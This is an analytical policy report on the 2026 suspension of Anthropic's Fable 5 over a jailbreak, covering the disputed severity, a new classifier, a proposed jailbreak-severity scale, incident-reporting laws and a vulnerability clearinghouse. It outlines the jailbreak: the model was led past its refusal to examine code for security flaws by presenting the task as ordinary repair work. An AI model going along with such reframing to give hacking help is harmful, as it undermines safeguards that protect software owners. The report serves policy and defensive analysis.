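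Whether the benefit of calling the police outweighs the harm depends largely on what the police do next. A quiet check against what local officers already know does little harm to an innocent person, and could be decisive if the user has weapons or a history of violence. Sending armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis could cause the death they were sent to prevent. A less visible harm is that some people who confide in chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts will stop if they expect the company to call the police, including some whom a good answer might have helped.

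Bans deserve a lower threshold than referrals because a vendor can undo them, but this argument holds only if appeals work. A programmer who loses an account for a month may lose a client, and a 10.6% success rate suggests that appeals to Anthropic are worth making. A platform can restore a lawful intimate image after two days, but no one can recall the copies of an unlawful one once it has spread. Hiding the image at once and reviewing it afterwards would protect the victim better than either a slow review or permanent removal on request, as long as the poster gets a real chance to object.

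More human review would reduce some of these errors, but it would require letting more people read private conversations. According to CIPPIC, Canadian officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged chats. Outside experts would have no commercial reason to stay silent, and might have caught a bad decision by the company's leaders. But they would also be reading the private conversations of people who have mostly done nothing wrong, so the case for using them is strongest in the small number of conversations where staff disagree.

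In its letter to the minister, OpenAI said it would work on transparency about its reports to police. Its transparency page for the first half of 2026 lists 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. It doesn't list how many users OpenAI reported on its own initiative, so the public can't tell how many more people have been reported because of the new threshold.

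## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and reporting to governments

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 off the market because of a jailbreak report, and the model was offline for 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading model. Researchers found the jailbreak while testing the model, and Anthropic knew of no harm from it.

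### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers that model better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable to the public with strong limits on such uses and gave Mythos only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to defend their own software.

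Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's limits. They told Anthropic first, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also reports. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's. He was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, doesn't discuss such conversations.

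On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model within 90 minutes. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21pm. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10pm it had taken both models offline for everyone.

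Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. It ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw privately, which is the first step of coordinated disclosure. But the government learned of the flaw within two days of the model's release, and Anthropic then had hours to respond. Under Project Zero's 90-day rule, it would have had until September.

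### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic gave the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling vulnerability reports. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. Willison (2026) reports that Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

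According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to examine the code for security problems. It helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work, and they then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris considers the researchers' work normal defensive work and doesn't count it as a bypass.

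Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the evening of 12 June, described the result as a small number of minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

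These tests are good evidence that the results in the Amazon paper weren't dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Tests on known or planted flaws can't show whether the technique would lead Fable to an unknown flaw that weaker models would miss. To test that, someone would have to use the technique on much harder code and compare Fable's results with those of other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only what was in the paper.

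A narrow jailbreak also does not show that the safeguards were otherwise secure. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington security think tank CNAS, notes that, according to Anthropic's own document on Fable, the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier jailbroken single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attempts before release.

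### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's case on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the barrier or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious, and said Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

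Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who made a similar complaint. It also reports that five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. If that is true, the problem was much larger than the one Moussouris describes, but the officials haven't named the companies or published their findings. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a demand to remove the model within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

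A White House official quoted by Politico called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The two accounts may describe the same calls. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and that other models could do the same, and officials could easily have taken this as a refusal. Anthropic's statement that evening also objected to withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak, which suggests that it had resisted at least that part of the request. But nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the only way to meet the deadline was to take the model offline.

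Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's finding. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Semafor reported a separate suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not mention this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

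Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the clearest official statement in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said this wasn't required. His explanation fits a broad concern about the model better than it fits Sacks's account, in which fixing one jailbreak would have settled the matter. Without the evaluation, outsiders can't tell how much the Amazon report influenced the order.

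Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that models like Mythos are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders would lose a useful tool while Chinese models kept improving. The letter is strong evidence of what working defenders can already do with other models, but weaker evidence about the Amazon paper, which Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read.

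An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that asking her to review the paper might have made matters worse. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. A company that wants a government to take an outside opinion seriously may do better to agree with it on the reviewer in advance, because each side can dismiss an expert the other chose.

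### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order relied on rules written mainly for goods and technical information. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to AI models and access to those models. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a chatbot's user receives any technology in this sense. The user gets replies to prompts but never sees the model's parameters or code.

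The government could answer that customers can copy a model through its replies, as Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the export rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its original code. Lutnick also cited a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted nationals of every foreign country. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

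### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic gives no rate for reworded versions of it, which matters because Nasr and colleagues found that most defences they tested failed once attackers adapted to them.

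The new classifier's benefit is harder to see because the fallback model is Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find every flaw in the report and reproduce the exploit. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards stop them. The classifier adds protection mainly where Fable would have found something that Opus 4.8 could not, and the published tests do not rule out such cases.

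The classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users already found the first version too restrictive. Anthropic hasn't said how many more requests the classifier blocks. If it blocked one more in every 200, a company whose programmers send 100,000 requests a day would have 500 more of them diverted to a weaker model. Moussouris correctly predicted that a fix would make the model worse for defenders. But if the 99% figure is accurate, she went too far in saying that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour.

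Much of what the public knows about the case comes from one side or the other.

| Claim | Who makes it | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Anthropic | The open letter makes a similar general claim about other models |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of uses of the technique | Anthropic | None published |
| CAISI's testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | Press and law firms repeat it from Anthropic |
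| No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable | Anthropic | None published |
| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks and unnamed officials | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
| Five other companies also got around the safeguards | Unnamed officials | CNAS mentions "several other companies" without details |
| The order rested on the government's own evaluation | Kessler | The government has not published the evaluation |

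Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* cites Anthropic as the source for CAISI's praise, while Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, presents the praise as fact. Anthropic's account is probably accurate, since CAISI could easily have contradicted it and the government did lift the controls, but a statement from CAISI with its test results would be much more useful.

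### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares CJS to CVSS, the system used to score ordinary software flaws.

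Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The score is lower if the model produces many wrong results, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the right ones.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
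- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero.

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

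Assessors may raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, because nobody can block the technique soon, or because an attacker could combine it with another open finding. The rule makes it harder for a vendor to argue for a lower score afterwards, but it doesn't limit the vendor's judgement on the four axes, where the vendor has most of its discretion. It is unclear whether an assessor can raise the level of a finding that scored zero on capability gain, because scoring stops at that point.

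Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that a vast number of other programs use. If a jailbreak had made a model find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe, because an attacker would have gained a way into countless systems that their owners didn't know how to protect. Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that produces the same output gives an attacker nothing new and rates CJS-0.

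This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a single jailbreak. Because the rating depends on which tools the assessor compared the jailbreak with, nobody can check it later unless it includes a date and a list of those tools.

### Who sets the baseline?

The Fable case shows how much the score depends on that list. In Anthropic's view, existing models could already do everything in the Amazon report, so the capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. If the officials were right that the jailbreak opened Mythos's full abilities, the gain was large, and the score would be higher still because the technique was easy to find. Using the scale would have narrowed the dispute, though not settled it, to one question both sides could test: what could the jailbroken Fable do that other models couldn't?

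Counting other companies' models as existing tools creates a further problem. Suppose five vendors each have a model that will write the same dangerous exploit. Each vendor can truthfully say that blocking its own model would make no difference, because an attacker could use another. All five then rate the flaw zero and none has a reason to fix it, although the public would be safer if they all did. The baseline also rises whenever anyone releases a capable model with weak safeguards, so careless vendors can lower the ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks. Assessors could avoid this by also publishing how harmful the output is in itself.

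Another weakness is that a confidentially reported technique scores zero for discoverability, even if an attacker could find it in an afternoon, unless the assessor considers it so easy to find that it is effectively public. The score rises if the researcher tires of waiting and publishes. This reflects a real increase in risk, but a vendor could use it to blame the researcher for the severity of a flaw the vendor had left unfixed.

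A vendor can't be relied on to rate the severity of its own flaws fairly when a high rating could take a product off the market. Anthropic had filed to go public when the government suspended Fable, so it had a strong incentive to believe that the finding was minor. It may well have been right, but a company in that position would probably have called a serious jailbreak minor too.

The government would also be an interested party if it assessed jailbreak reports alone. Before the suspension, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, though Sacks denied that this was connected to the suspension. CNAS proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and match the response to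 the risk. This process would have produced the comparison with other models that the public record lacks. Publishing scores on each axis, and giving the vendor and the reporter a right to submit their own, would make a political judgement easier to spot.

CNAS suggests four axes. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, though ease of weaponisation partly covers it. Depth matters because a jailbreak that lasts through hours of autonomous work may let an attacker run a whole operation, while one that yields a single answer leaves most of the work to a person.

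A simple trial could show whether the scale is reliable. The vendor, the researcher who found the flaw and an outside laboratory would each grade the same 50 jailbreaks without seeing the others' scores. If the vendor's grades were consistently lower, users of the scale would know how much to adjust them. If the three disagreed at random, the definitions would need revising before any government relied on them.

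### When the law requires a report

Amazon told the government about a jailbreak that nobody had used to cause harm. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents, but these duties begin much later, usually after someone has been hurt.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
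| Main triggers | Injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control over it; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code |
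| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition would exclude many attacks by people who use a jailbroken model as a tool, however large the losses.

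In the EU, the duty to report applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets a deadline for each type of harm. A provider has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

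A jailbreak alone would not qualify under any of the three. Amazon's researchers did not injure anyone, steal a model or disrupt a service. California's clause on deception doesn't apply either, because it concerns a model that deceives its own developer, whereas in a jailbreak a person gets around the safeguards. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer to covering jailbreaks. It included critical failures of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced this with wording like California's.

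The laws also differ once someone uses a jailbreak to do harm. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Under the EU code, the provider would have to report the death within ten days of learning of the model's role. California law would probably not require a report of one death in an attack directed by a person, because nobody stole the model, it didn't escape control, and the harm fell far short of the catastrophic threshold.

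EU regulators could also learn of a serious jailbreak through the safety reports that the code's signatories give the AI Office on each model. Signatories must update a report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak of a model whose safety depended on its classifiers might well require an update, though a narrow one that gave access to routine defensive work probably would not.

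The two state laws may also face federal opposition. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) explains that the president's 2 June order on AI builds on a December 2025 order about overriding state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but the uncertainty gives developers a reason to watch the federal government more closely than the governments of California and New York.

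### Promises in place of a rule

Anthropic's duty to tell the US government about jailbreaks comes from its own promises. It has agreed to quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give them early access to its most capable models, and share new safeguards for testing. It is also setting up a team to monitor its channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. The promises don't set a fixed deadline or define "significant", although the CJS scale could supply a definition.

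Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which ended the controls, lists three commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic must detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. The letter gives no criteria for that decision and no right to notice or appeal.

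A breach could therefore bring a far heavier penalty than under SB 53, where fines reach $1 million per violation, even though the obligations are much vaguer. They also bind only one company. Kessler told the House committee that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the president's order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of that order, describes the process as voluntary and states that nothing in the section on releasing models authorises mandatory licensing. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process that applies equally to all developers.

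The case also makes it riskier for a vendor to be open about a jailbreak. Before June, a company that confirmed a researcher's finding might have to pay a bounty and update a classifier. Now it might be unable to sell its product for weeks, which gives it a reason to dispute findings or keep them from outsiders. A rule that required prompt reports but tied the government's response to an agreed severity level would weaken that incentive, because a company that reported a minor jailbreak could expect to keep selling the model.

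### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The same presidential order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate reports of ordinary software flaws. The government announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says it was already operating and is housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the agencies responsible for domestic cybersecurity. Companies, open-source projects and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

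Under the order, Gold Eagle coordinates scanning so that participants don't duplicate work, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches. These tasks address the problem Stenberg describes at curl, where AI tools find flaws faster than people can assess them. A project could receive one confirmed report instead of ten overlapping ones. But Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and better coordination won't increase the number of maintainers available to do the work.

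SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the government hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would work with existing federal programmes. A central list of serious unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for thieves. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

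Anthropic has promised to take part. The software flaws that Fable or Mythos finds would fit Gold Eagle well, because each has an owner who can write a patch. But the order mentions only software vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak of Fable would not fit. An officially run channel for jailbreaks, like the one CNAS proposes, would have to be built separately or added to Gold Eagle by changing its remit.
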